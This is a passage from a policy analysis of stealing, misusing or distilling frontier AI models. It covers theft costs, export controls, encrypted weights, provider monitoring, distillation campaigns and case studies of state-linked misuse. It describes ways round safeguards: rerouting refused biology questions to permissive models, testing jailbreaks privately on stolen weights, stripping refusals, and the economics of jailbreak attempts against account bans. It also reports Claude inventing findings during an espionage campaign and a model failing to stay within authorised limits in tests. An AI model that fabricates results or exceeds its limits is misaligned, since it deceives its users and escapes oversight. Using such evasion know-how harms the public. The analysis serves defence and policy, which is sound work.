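Most of the costs above are small next to the cost of training a frontier model. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that this could change. Developers had begun to improve results by having models compute much more for each question, for example by writing out long chains of reasoning. Ord considers what happens if training stops growing at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, while the computing used for each answer grows a hundredfold.

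In that case, theft saves the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, and Ord says that cost falls by about a factor of four each year as chips and methods improve. RAND cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4. At Ord's rate, a similar model would cost about $20 million a year later and $1.2 million after three years. The thief would still have to pay for all the inference. If they used the model on anything like the scale of today's leading models, inference would make up most of their total cost and far exceed the training cost they had avoided.

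Ord suggests, as a rule of thumb, that multiplying inference compute by ten is worth about as much as multiplying training compute by 10^0.7, or about five. A hundredfold increase in inference is then worth about 25 times as much training. By this rule, a thief with only enough computing power for a hundredth of the intended inference would get results like those of a model trained with about 1/25 as much compute.

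Ord recognises that the argument depends on where developers spend the extra computing power. He also describes a scenario in which they use it during training, for instance to produce high-quality solutions from which the next model learns. The gains then end up in the weights, so a thief gets them without repeating the computation. He calls the effects of this scenario more ambiguous. Large 4 looks more like this case. The three weeks of extra training raised its Terminal-Bench score and cut the tokens it wrote on the test by 30%, so a thief who took the later version would get better answers with less inference.

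Saved training cost is also a poor measure of what stolen weights are worth to a buyer who could not have trained the model at any price. A government without the necessary data and unpublished methods could not train a model like GPT-4 by spending $20 million.

The most important objection to Ord's conclusion is that it depends on scale. It holds for a company that steals a model to serve millions of customers, but not for an intelligence service with a few valuable tasks, because a few tasks need little computing in total even when each one uses a lot. Ord notes that users can spend a thousand times more on a hard problem than on an easy one.

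Pesoli and colleagues analyse a case of this kind. Anthropic ran its Mythos Preview model a thousand times in search of security flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The campaign cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most publicised flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be, so $20,000 is the fairer price. These figures come from Anthropic and reflect its own systems, not a thief's. For comparison, $20,000 would rent the $129-an-hour server for about six and a half days. If the work needed a hundred times as much inference, as in Ord's scenario, it would cost $2 million, only a fifth of RAND's budget for an ordinary state operation.

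The possible rewards are much larger. Pesoli and colleagues cite a 2024 price list on which a broker offered $5 million to $7 million for a secret way into an iPhone. They warn against comparing such prices with the cost of a model's findings, because a suspected flaw is far from a reliable attack. In another Anthropic experiment, several hundred attempts costing about $4,000 produced two crude attacks on Firefox, which worked only in a test version without some of the browser's protections. Experts also have to check the results. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that the expert time for 112 Firefox reports costs between $5,600 and $56,000, which could easily exceed the computing bill. An attacker has to pay those experts whether the model is stolen or rented, so their cost doesn't weaken the case for theft.

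### Export controls and locked weights

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and several other countries. These controls limit how many chips a country can gather, which matters a great deal for training but much less to a thief who needs one server. Sixteen H200 chips are about 0.4% of the number Mistral used to train Large 4, and a state that has been buying or smuggling chips for years will have that many to spare. A thief can also rent chips abroad under a false name, although the stolen file then sits on someone else's machine.

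Chip controls can still make the theft less useful. On older chips, a half-byte copy saves memory without the extra speed, and the model might run at a tenth of the efficiency it would have on newer chips if NVIDIA's comparison is right. That would turn a $20,000 campaign into a $200,000 one, which a state could easily afford. But a company trying to serve a whole country might need tens of thousands of extra chips that it isn't allowed to import.

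Controls on the models themselves don't affect a copy that a thief already has. A US rule published in January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May, days before companies had to comply, the government announced that it was withdrawing the rule. In June 2026, the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to a Russian news report, *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). Such rules stop honest customers and make accounts harder to get, so they may make theft more attractive to the buyers they exclude.

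With hardware-bound encryption, the developer stores the weights in encrypted form, and a separate system releases the key only to a chip that proves its identity and shows that it is running approved software. The chip decrypts the weights inside its own protected area, so a copied file is unusable on any other machine. NVIDIA has offered a version of this, called confidential computing, since its H100 chips, and RAND recommends it for protecting weights while they are in use.

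The benefit is that the thief needs both the file and the key. In the earlier example, a $10 million operation had a one in four chance of getting the file, for an average cost of $40 million per success. If the chance of getting the key is one in five, the combined chance is 5% and the average cost rises to $200 million, assuming the two attempts are independent. An insider who can approve software for the protected chips could defeat both protections at once.

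The protection also has to cover the weights everywhere they go. Researchers need to load them to continue training, and engineers need to convert them for new hardware. A thief who gets an unencrypted copy at any of these stages doesn't have to break the encryption. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, which showed that someone with physical access to a server could also defeat several widely used protections of this kind with inexpensive equipment.

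## What does possession of the weights give that an account does not?

An account can cost a few dollars and a successful theft tens of millions. Both let an attacker get answers from a frontier model, but theft also gives the attacker control of it. Whoever holds the weights can decide how to use the model, how to change it and how long to keep it, all in secret. An account holder can do only what the provider allows, for as long as the provider allows it.

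### An account and a stolen copy side by side

| | Account | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the use | The provider, and any reseller in between | The thief, and perhaps the owner of rented hardware |
| Who can end it | The provider, at any time | Only the thief |
| Later improvements to safeguards | Reach every user the provider applies them to | Never reach the copy |
| Retraining | Only if the provider sells it | As much as the thief can afford |
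| Copying | The weights stay with the provider | As many copies as the thief wants |
| Whether the owner knows | The provider usually has records, but may read them late | Only if the owner notices the theft |
| New versions | Arrive on release | Need another theft |

Providers improve their safeguards by studying misuse. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, then updated its filters to detect the behaviour it found in the most dangerous ones. Those filters would not apply to someone running a stolen copy of the model.

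A thief can also test jailbreaks in private. Each failed attempt through an account risks a ban, but someone with the weights can try as many as they like on their own machine and use only the successful ones on the public service. The provider's separate filters might still block these, but the refusal training would be the same, so a theft could make the model easier to misuse through accounts.

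The weights are easy to share, but a state agency has reason to keep them to itself. If ten organisations held copies and each had a 5% chance of leaking theirs in any year, the chance of at least one leak within two years would be about 64%, assuming the leaks were independent. After a leak, anyone with the hardware would have the same advantage as the state.

### An espionage campaign on the provider's own servers

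In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking operation that used Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers built software that split each attack among many copies of Claude, and they misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the riskier steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes checking the result.

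The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that they got into a handful. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, which made the hackers' work harder because they had to check everything.

The hackers' sustained activity, which peaked at several requests a second, eventually exposed them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic's investigators mapped the campaign, banned accounts as they found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, but the hackers had been active long enough to steal data from at least one technology company and, it seems, to hand lasting access to other teams.

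Banning the accounts stopped Claude from helping the hackers further, but it didn't remove them from networks they had already entered. Only the victims could do that, so Anthropic's warnings to them were at least as important as the bans. Anthropic knew whom to warn because the hackers had told Claude which organisations to attack. If the hackers had run stolen weights on their own machines, the victims would have had to detect the intrusions on their own.

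An attack using stolen weights could still be detected, because it has to cross the victim's network. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking spy group that attacked hotel internet systems, among other targets, to reach people connected with Ukraine. Microsoft had already published a report on the hotel attacks in July 2026, without needing to see the group's prompts. Anthropic could also see the group's planning, which covered more than 20 organisations. A provider's records are most useful for learning about targets that the attackers haven't reached yet.

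### Research that could support biological weapons

The same September 2026 report contains five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic does not name the scientists, their institutions or their countries, and does not claim that the scientists meant harm. All of the work could also have had peaceful uses, such as vaccines or painkillers.

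The longest case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain and fever for weeks or months and has no licensed treatment. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, and the changes proposed here concerned how well the virus spreads and evades immunity.

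The filter had blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic investigated further because the application described work at a military research institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. The platform operated in places where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and it sent its users' requests through a service that kept no record of them. But its developers also used Claude to build the platform, through resold and fake accounts whose requests were recorded.

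Anthropic finished its investigation that month. It banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the requests, and told governments and the other AI companies involved. The operator was back within days. Within weeks, the developers were working from consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the scientists kept using Claude through services that stored nothing.

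Meanwhile, the developers had changed the platform to send biology questions that Claude would refuse to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code because the developers presented the change as a fix for unnecessary refusals. The virus research had also advanced, and Claude helped edit its results. Anthropic concluded from these documents that the project had gone beyond a proposal.

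The ban therefore delayed the operator by only a few days, but the filter blocked the riskiest questions, which were then taken elsewhere. Anthropic also learned that a sensitive project existed and was advancing, which it could not have learned if the scientists had used a stolen copy. This information may be harder to get by other means in biology than in hacking, because laboratory work leaves no trace on a victim's network.

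In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. Anthropic found the account in May 2026. Its filters had confined the work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, both in Anthropic's weakest class of models, and the researcher had to move to Haiku when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4. Anthropic judges that the help was mainly clerical. With the weights of a stronger model, the researcher would have faced no filters or retirement date and could have removed the model's refusals cheaply.

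The other three cases met little resistance. One customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins. The filters allowed their work by design, because the filters target known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and research on new toxins can also produce medicines. For work like this, an account already provides the model's help, so stealing the weights would add little except secrecy.

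Anthropic also checked 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It treats the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers keep getting round its controls, but does not claim that an attack using Claude is near. Outsiders can't inspect the records, and the findings support policies that Anthropic already favours, such as storing data and vetting users.

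### What the provider misses

Anthropic can report only the misuse it finds, and it found some of these cases late. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen API key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for missiles and test-fired a rocket before losing its accounts. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude to explain the failure.

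Individual requests may also look harmless. One company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles over two weeks in April 2026, and talked to at least 25,000 people through them. Each conversation looked like ordinary role play because neither the deception nor the money was visible in it. A provider has to compare many conversations to notice a scheme like that.

When an attacker uses several models, each provider sees only part of the activity. After the chikungunya platform changed its routing, the other companies received the sensitive questions without the history that had made Anthropic suspicious. Companies can share what they know, as Anthropic did, but no one shares records from a model the attacker runs privately. A Chinese defence researcher who used Claude to build software for targeting air defences also ran a model on an internal network, where Anthropic couldn't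 see it.

Some customers have zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and answers once it has processed them. This matters to banks, hospitals and law firms. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for these customers judge each interaction separately, although some serious risks may be visible only across several.

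When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it began storing business customers' data for 30 days. Many customers objected, particularly in regulated industries. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which the records stay in the customer's own cloud storage, automated systems check a rolling window of them for signs of serious misuse, and any warning goes to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to look at the data. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention.

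Warning the customer works well when a criminal has stolen a bank's login, because the bank wants to know. It helps much less when the customer is misusing the model or secretly reselling it, because the warning then goes to the person responsible. It therefore matters a great deal how the provider decides which customers are eligible for this arrangement.

In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a different answer, Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal. Sending the signal to the provider avoids relying on customers to be honest, but investigators would learn much less from a narrow signal than from the prompts that named the espionage group's targets. OpenAI was still testing the system with early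 customers at the time.

Even when a provider spots misuse, the attacker may return. If the provider takes d days to close an account and the attacker takes r days to replace it, then

share of time with access = d ÷ (d + r)

The stolen key in the ShinyHunters case lasted about 21 days. If a replacement took three days, the attacker would have access 88% of the time. If the provider closed each account after one day, the share would fall to 25%. A provider can't easily change how long replacement takes, so it gains most from finding misuse faster. A thief with the weights has access 100% of the time, which is only a large improvement over an account if the provider closes accounts quickly.

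The formula assumes that the provider knows nothing about the attacker behind each new account, which makes the attacker's position look slightly better than it is. A returning attacker gives the provider more evidence, and Anthropic learned much of what it knows about the chikungunya platform after the first bans. An intelligence service would probably mind revealing that evidence more than losing a few days.

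### What a ban can't take back

Banning an account prevents further use of the model, but the attacker keeps everything the model has already produced. A consultant in Mali, probably working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance system that covers about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. The system runs on its operator's own machines with local models. Anthropic banned the consultant and acknowledged that this had no effect on the finished system.

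The Yemeni group also kept what it had built, including simulation software that works without Claude. But its rocket had just failed a test, and it lost access to the model it had been using to find out why. Revocation does the most damage when the work is unfinished and still needs the model. Someone who needs only one program or one missing fact loses little if the account is revoked the day after they get it.

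Owning the weights is less of an advantage for short tasks. An attacker who gets the answer before their account is banned has nearly everything that someone who stole the weights would have. In a weapons programme or spying operation that lasts years, someone with the weights can count on having the same model throughout.

### Abilities that ordinary accounts don't offer

The comparison so far has been between a thief and an account holder who use the same model, but some models have no public accounts. In April 2026, Anthropic gave access to Mythos to a small group of companies that included Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them strengthen their defences before attackers got similar tools, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

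Within the month, Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had reached Mythos, one of the best hacking models in the world, through a supplier's systems. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, describes a contractor's employee who got in and shared the access with a small group. The group reportedly asked Mythos only for simple things, such as websites, to avoid Anthropic's attention. With the weights, they could have used it for anything, including hacking, without Anthropic seeing.

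Anthropic said it had found no sign of a breach beyond the supplier's systems. It confirmed the investigation a day after Bloomberg's report, so it is unclear whether its own monitoring had noticed the group. In September, the company said none of the malicious cyber operations it had disrupted since December 2025 had used Mythos. That is encouraging, but people who use the model quietly for harmless tasks would be hard to count.

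Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would similarly limit GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The company had rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its risk framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, according to The Free Press Journal. If the two versions have the same weights and differ mainly in their filters, a thief who steals either one gets the restricted abilities.

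Other models never reach customers. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Such a model could give a thief capabilities that customers lack, but the thief would have to control it without OpenAI's staff and monitoring. The head start might also be short, since Gray Swan was already testing GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

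Developers also keep versions without some or all of the safeguards to measure what the safeguards do, as Anthropic did with its Constitutional Classifiers. Stealing such a version would save the thief only the cheap step of removing refusals, so the thief would gain more from a model whose abilities the public can't access.

An attacker can get these abilities by stealing the weights, using an insider, or passing the vetting under false pretences. Someone who deceives the vetting team still has an account that the provider can watch and close. Insiders can include suppliers' staff, as in the Mythos case, and they may only be able to use the model on the company's own systems. Only the further step of copying the weights gives the attacker lasting control.

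An arrest at OpenAI suggests that the insider threat is real. On 13 October 2026, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer charged with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI company. The charges concern conversations and internal documents, not weights, and no court has ruled on them. Former employees told reporters that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. In August, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one person familiar with the matter.

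### Why a theft can't be undone

A company can change leaked passwords, but it has no similar remedy for stolen weights, because the copy doesn't need anything from the company. Retraining the original, withdrawing it from sale or deleting it would not affect the copy.

Recovering the stolen copy wouldn't guarantee that the thief had lost the weights either. Police can seize a server without knowing whether another copy exists, and a government that agreed to delete the file would have no way to prove that it had. Hardware-bound encryption would let the owner withhold the key, but this would only help if the thief had taken the encrypted file and not a plain copy.

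The owner can make the copy obsolete sooner only by building something better, which then needs protecting too.

### What a developer or government could still do

A developer that notices the theft while the file is still being transferred can prevent most of the loss, because a thief with a small part of the weights has no working model. The friendly testers who reached Anthropic's Slack messages in October 2026 were apparently researchers at Cathedral, whose AI agent found a way in after less than 12 hours. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, says Anthropic stated that its monitoring had noticed some of the activity before the researchers reported it, and that the company closed the access the same day. The researchers reached sales, personnel and IT data, but no weights.

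If the company limits outbound data to one megabyte per second, a thief can copy less than 2% of a five-terabyte model in a day, so a same-day response is fast enough.

Even after the thief has all the weights, the developer knows the model better than the thief does. It can find out which version was stolen and whether the thief also took the code, settings and filters. It could use its own test results to show a government what the model can help with. It could then change the model on its public service, so that jailbreaks the thief perfects in private are less likely to work there.

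If the stolen model is good at hacking, the most useful response may be to give more defenders access to the same model. They could find and fix the flaws the thief is likely to look for, much as Project Glasswing's members were meant to do before any theft. The thief can't use a flaw against computers that have installed the fix. Biological threats have no equally quick remedy, because developing a vaccine or treatment takes far longer than repairing software.

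Unlike a company, a government can charge or sanction the people involved, restrict their supply of chips, and ask cloud companies to check whether the model is running on rented machines. These measures work better against criminals than against states, since prosecutors can't easily reach a foreign intelligence officer and a state may already own enough hardware. A government could also retaliate, or threaten to, although that might do more to deter the next theft than to limit the damage from this one.

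The theft is easier to detect if the thief sells access to the model. The developer could buy some answers and check them for the unusual patterns its own model produces, and investigators could then follow the payments. If an intelligence service uses the model only internally, the developer has no answers to check.

The developer would also have to decide when to tell people. In the espionage case, Anthropic warned affected organisations during its investigation but waited until November to publish. After a theft, a few weeks of silence could help investigators watch the thief's remaining access but would leave potential victims less time to prepare.

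## Can an attacker copy a model through its API instead of stealing it?

An attacker who saves enough of a model's answers can train another model on them, even after losing the account. This method, called distillation, gives the attacker a model to keep, but it is an imitation of the original.

### How the copying works

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing a likely one. A developer distilling its own model can train a smaller model to match all those probabilities. An API customer usually sees only the finished text, which carries much less information, and so needs many more examples. The customer writes prompts that call for the skill they want to copy, collects the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains an existing model on the rest. That model must already be good at language and programming, because a few million answers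 are far too little text to train one from scratch.

An attacker can also use the model's answers as the practice tasks and grading that reinforcement learning needs. According to Anthropic, distillers have the model generate tens of thousands of tasks, and DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric.

### The accusations of 2026

In February, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others were distilling their models. Google described an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*). Anthropic claimed over 16 million exchanges, as described earlier, and attributed 3.4 million of them to Moonshot. It says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types and sought skills in programming, data analysis and operating a computer.

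In a memorandum of 23 April, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract abilities from American models. The government promised to share information, help companies coordinate their defences and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. Uren calls these steps reasonable but too weak to stop the campaigns, and regrets that the memorandum left out tighter limits on chip exports.

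The largest campaign on record was under way at the time. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Euronext, 2026). That total averages about 640,000 exchanges a day and exceeds the total for the three February campaigns combined.

On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies accused one of the six, Moonshot, of distilling 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5.

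OpenAI followed on 30 September, accusing people associated with Moonshot of being at the core of a July campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the working notes that a model writes before it answers and that customers don't see. The campaign involved 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, mostly on 24 and 25 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded and that it had stopped them by 28 July. It wasn't sure that one actor was behind them all.

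### What the evidence rests on

Almost every number above comes from a company that sells the model in question. Anthropic counted the exchanges on its own servers and used network addresses, request data and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners to identify the companies it accuses. It also wants the government to act against those companies.

The advisory is the closest thing to independent confirmation, but it relies partly on the same disclosures. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies cite MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which Anthropic had described in February, and rely on industry disclosures for the size of the account networks. The agencies may also have unpublished intelligence. They say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness,"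 but SecureWorld notes that they present no direct evidence of state direction.

According to SecureWorld, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3. That can't be right as described, because R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August. DeepSeek later released updated versions of R1 and V3, so the agencies may have meant those.

The agencies also call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They seem to infer this largely from the scale of the campaigns. That scale shows that the companies value the answers, but it doesn't show how much their models learn from them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), written before the advisory, argues for sanctions on the accused companies but acknowledges that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any of them.

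Chinese officials have rejected the accusations each time. The embassy in Washington called the April memorandum "pure slander," and the Ministry of Commerce called the September advisory "groundless," according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. The ministry also described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times.

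This is as much a defense of the practice as a denial of the campaigns, and it is somewhat persuasive. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* notes that the American company Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its own model. But Moonshot gives K2.5 away, while Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China.

The accused companies have said little. None of the six answered The Next Web's request for comment on the advisory (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 came from distillation. One employee, Randy Xian, mocked the idea by noting that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July, two weeks before K3 launched on 15 July, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026).

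Fifteen days is too short to train such a model from scratch, but Anthropic first released Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3's launch, and distillation happens late in training. At the pace Anthropic reports for Alibaba, a company could collect 23 million exchanges in five weeks. The dates therefore limit how much Fable 5 could have contributed to K3 but don't rule out a contribution. The July spike in requests to OpenAI is weaker evidence about K3 because it came after the launch.

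### What a campaign costs

The bill at list prices is

cost = E × (i × P + o × Q) ÷ 1,000,000

where E is the number of exchanges, i and o are the tokens that the model reads and writes in each one, and P and Q are the prices per million. The next table uses the prices of Claude Opus 4.6, $5 for input and $25 for output. A short exchange reads 1,000 tokens and writes 2,000. A long one, such as a step in a programming job where the model rereads the code, reads 20,000 and writes 2,000. These token counts are assumptions, since Anthropic has published only the number of exchanges.

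| Company | Exchanges Anthropic reports | Cost if short | Cost if long |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | $8,250 | $22,500 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | $187,000 | $510,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | $715,000 | $1.95 million |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | $1.58 million | $4.32 million |

The figures in the last column are probably too high, because providers usually discount input that a program sends repeatedly. Copying a better model would cost more. Fortune (2026) gives Fable 5's output price as $50, so a campaign of Alibaba's size would cost $2.9 million for output alone.

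Distillers probably don't pay list prices. Chinese resellers were charging one yuan per dollar of list price in May, and at that rate Alibaba's tokens would have cost between $220,000 and $600,000. The agencies also say that companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, according to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’*. Buying 25,000 accounts would add $50,000 at $2 each, or $5 million at $200 each, which is more than the tokens would have cost.

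The attacker then has to train a model on the answers. Training takes roughly six calculations per token for each weight the model uses. Alibaba's short exchanges contain 86 billion tokens, and a model like Mistral Large 4 uses 49 billion weights per token, so one pass over them takes about 2.5 × 10²² calculations. On chips that each do 300 trillion useful calculations a second, that is about 23,500 chip-hours, or $118,000 to $376,000 at rents of $5 to $16 an hour. Training on the long exchanges would cost about seven times as much. Collection and one pass of training together would cost between $1.7 million and $7 million at list prices.

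That is 2–9% of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4, and American developers now spend billions on computing. But the comparison makes distillation look cheaper than it is, because the $7 million covers only improving an existing model. It leaves out the cost of training that model, the staff, the failed attempts and any reinforcement learning.

The advisory calls DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it excludes the cost of distilled data. By the same calculation, the Claude exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek would add at most $22,500, and even a campaign of Alibaba's size would not double the total. This casts doubt on the advisory's objection, though the objection is much stronger if the cost of the data means what American companies spent to develop the copied abilities.

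### How much carries over

The White House memorandum says that models from these campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original," as Defense One (2026) quotes it. But they perform comparably on selected benchmarks at a lower cost, according to the summary in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026).

The Decoder (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks, but that an independent British test found its hacking ability far behind the frontier, and that its mathematics lagged too. The Decoder suggests that both gaps could be signs of distillation. Safeguards might explain the hacking gap, because filters that block hacking requests also stop a distiller from collecting the answers. But Moonshot could have produced the same pattern without distillation, by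 training K3 for the skills that popular benchmarks measure.

Other evidence suggests that K3 is more than a copy. The Information reported that it ranked first on a coding leaderboard run by the company Arena, ahead of Fable 5. Arena's chief executive said this challenged the view that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. A model trained only to imitate another would rarely outperform it, so Moonshot probably added something of its own, although it could also have combined the strengths of several models.

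*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the agencies accuse Z.AI of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and that Anthropic warns Z.AI's GLM-5.3 rivals Mythos in hacking. Neither of those two models is Mythos, so if both claims are true, Z.AI reached that level through its own training, through general programming skill that it partly distilled, or through both. In its June letter, Anthropic similarly argues that distillation helps China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview, which ordinary customers couldn't use.

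The most direct way to measure the gain from distillation would be to train the same model with and without the collected answers. The accused companies could do this but have little reason to publish the result. Outsiders can't easily measure the gain, which probably varies with the skill being copied and the distiller's competence, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

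### Whether safeguards carry over

The provider's filters and monitoring run on its own servers, so they don't apply to a copied model, just as they don't apply to a stolen one. Refusals could carry over, because a model trained on another's refusals will learn to refuse. But an attacker who wants programming skill collects answers to programming questions, which contain few refusals, and can delete any that appear.

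The distiller can also choose which restrictions to copy. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid topics that China censors. The White House claims in its memorandum that distillers deliberately remove security protocols, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

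Few measurements show how distillation affects a model's restraints. Just Security says that academic and industry research suggests it can weaken them, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's low refusal rate in Mistral's tests may only reflect how little refusal training DeepSeek did. Weaker restraints make little difference to a determined attacker, who could cheaply remove refusals from a stolen copy anyway. They matter more when the distiller publishes the weights, because people who couldn't have removed the refusals themselves then get a permissive model.

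### Making the answers worth less

A provider has to act while the distiller is still collecting answers. Anthropic caught MiniMax before it had released the model it was training, but by then MiniMax had made 13 million exchanges.

The agencies recommend better detection, sharing information between companies, and quietly giving worse answers to suspected distillers. If a provider detected 80% of a campaign's exchanges and answered them with a weaker model, the distiller would pay five times as much per useful answer, which would raise Alibaba's lower bill from $1.6 million to $7.9 million. The distiller would also have to work out which answers are bad. The Next Web objects that customers mistaken for distillers would unknowingly get worse answers, and a customer who runs large tests can look much like a distiller.

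Just Security reports that AI companies were still sharing little information about distillation in April because they were unsure what competition law allowed. Government penalties are also uncertain. Export controls don't cover distillation, according to Osmonbekov (2026), and a bill that a House committee advanced in April would allow sanctions on distillers but not require them.

### When distillation can replace theft

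A company that wants a good general model to sell has little reason to steal weights. Distillation costs a few million dollars, while a successful theft in the earlier example costs $40 million on average. The company's product can also succeed without matching the original model.

An intelligence service that copies a model through its API gets some of the secrecy of theft. The provider can tell from the training prompts which skills the service wants, but never sees the targets it later uses them on. The service needs a strong model to start from, people who can train it and enough chips, whereas stolen weights can run on a single server. Chips are a constraint. Uren reports that DeepSeek's V4 was significantly late because the company first tried to train it on Chinese-designed chips. The copy also becomes outdated, as stolen weights do, so a service that wants to keep up has to keep collecting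 answers from the provider's model.

A criminal with $10,000 could buy 100,000 short exchanges for $5,500 and train a small model on them. That might produce a useful tool for one narrow job, but not a substitute for a frontier model.

Distillation works badly for abilities that the provider blocks, unless the attacker has a reliable jailbreak. An attacker who wants 100,000 answers on dangerous biology would need about 3.4 million attempts at the 2.9% success rate that Gray Swan measured for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the provider closes each account after ten attempts, the attacker needs roughly 345,000 accounts, which cost $690,000 at $2 each or $10 million at $30. A universal jailbreak that works 75% of the time would cut this to about 13,000 accounts, or $27,000 to $400,000.

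An outsider can't collect answers from a model that has no outside customers, but an insider could still save them. At four bytes per token, 100,000 answers of 2,000 tokens come to 800 megabytes, which would take about 22 hours to send over a connection limited to 10 kilobytes per second. Sending one terabyte of weights over the same connection would take more than three years.

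## How far do open-weight models lower the value of either attack?

Any attacker can use an open-weight model instead, so a jailbreak or a theft is worth only the capability it adds. If the best open model can already do the attacker's task, a closed model adds nothing. Otherwise, the attack is worth the closed model's advantage on that task, until an open model catches up.

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, meaning how long ago the best closed models could do what the best open ones can do now. A short lag lowers the value of both attacks, but it lowers the value of stolen weights more. An attacker with working jailbreaks can switch to each new closed model as it comes out, and so stays ahead of the open models by the full lag. A stolen copy doesn't improve, so the open models catch up with it.

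### The lag in general ability

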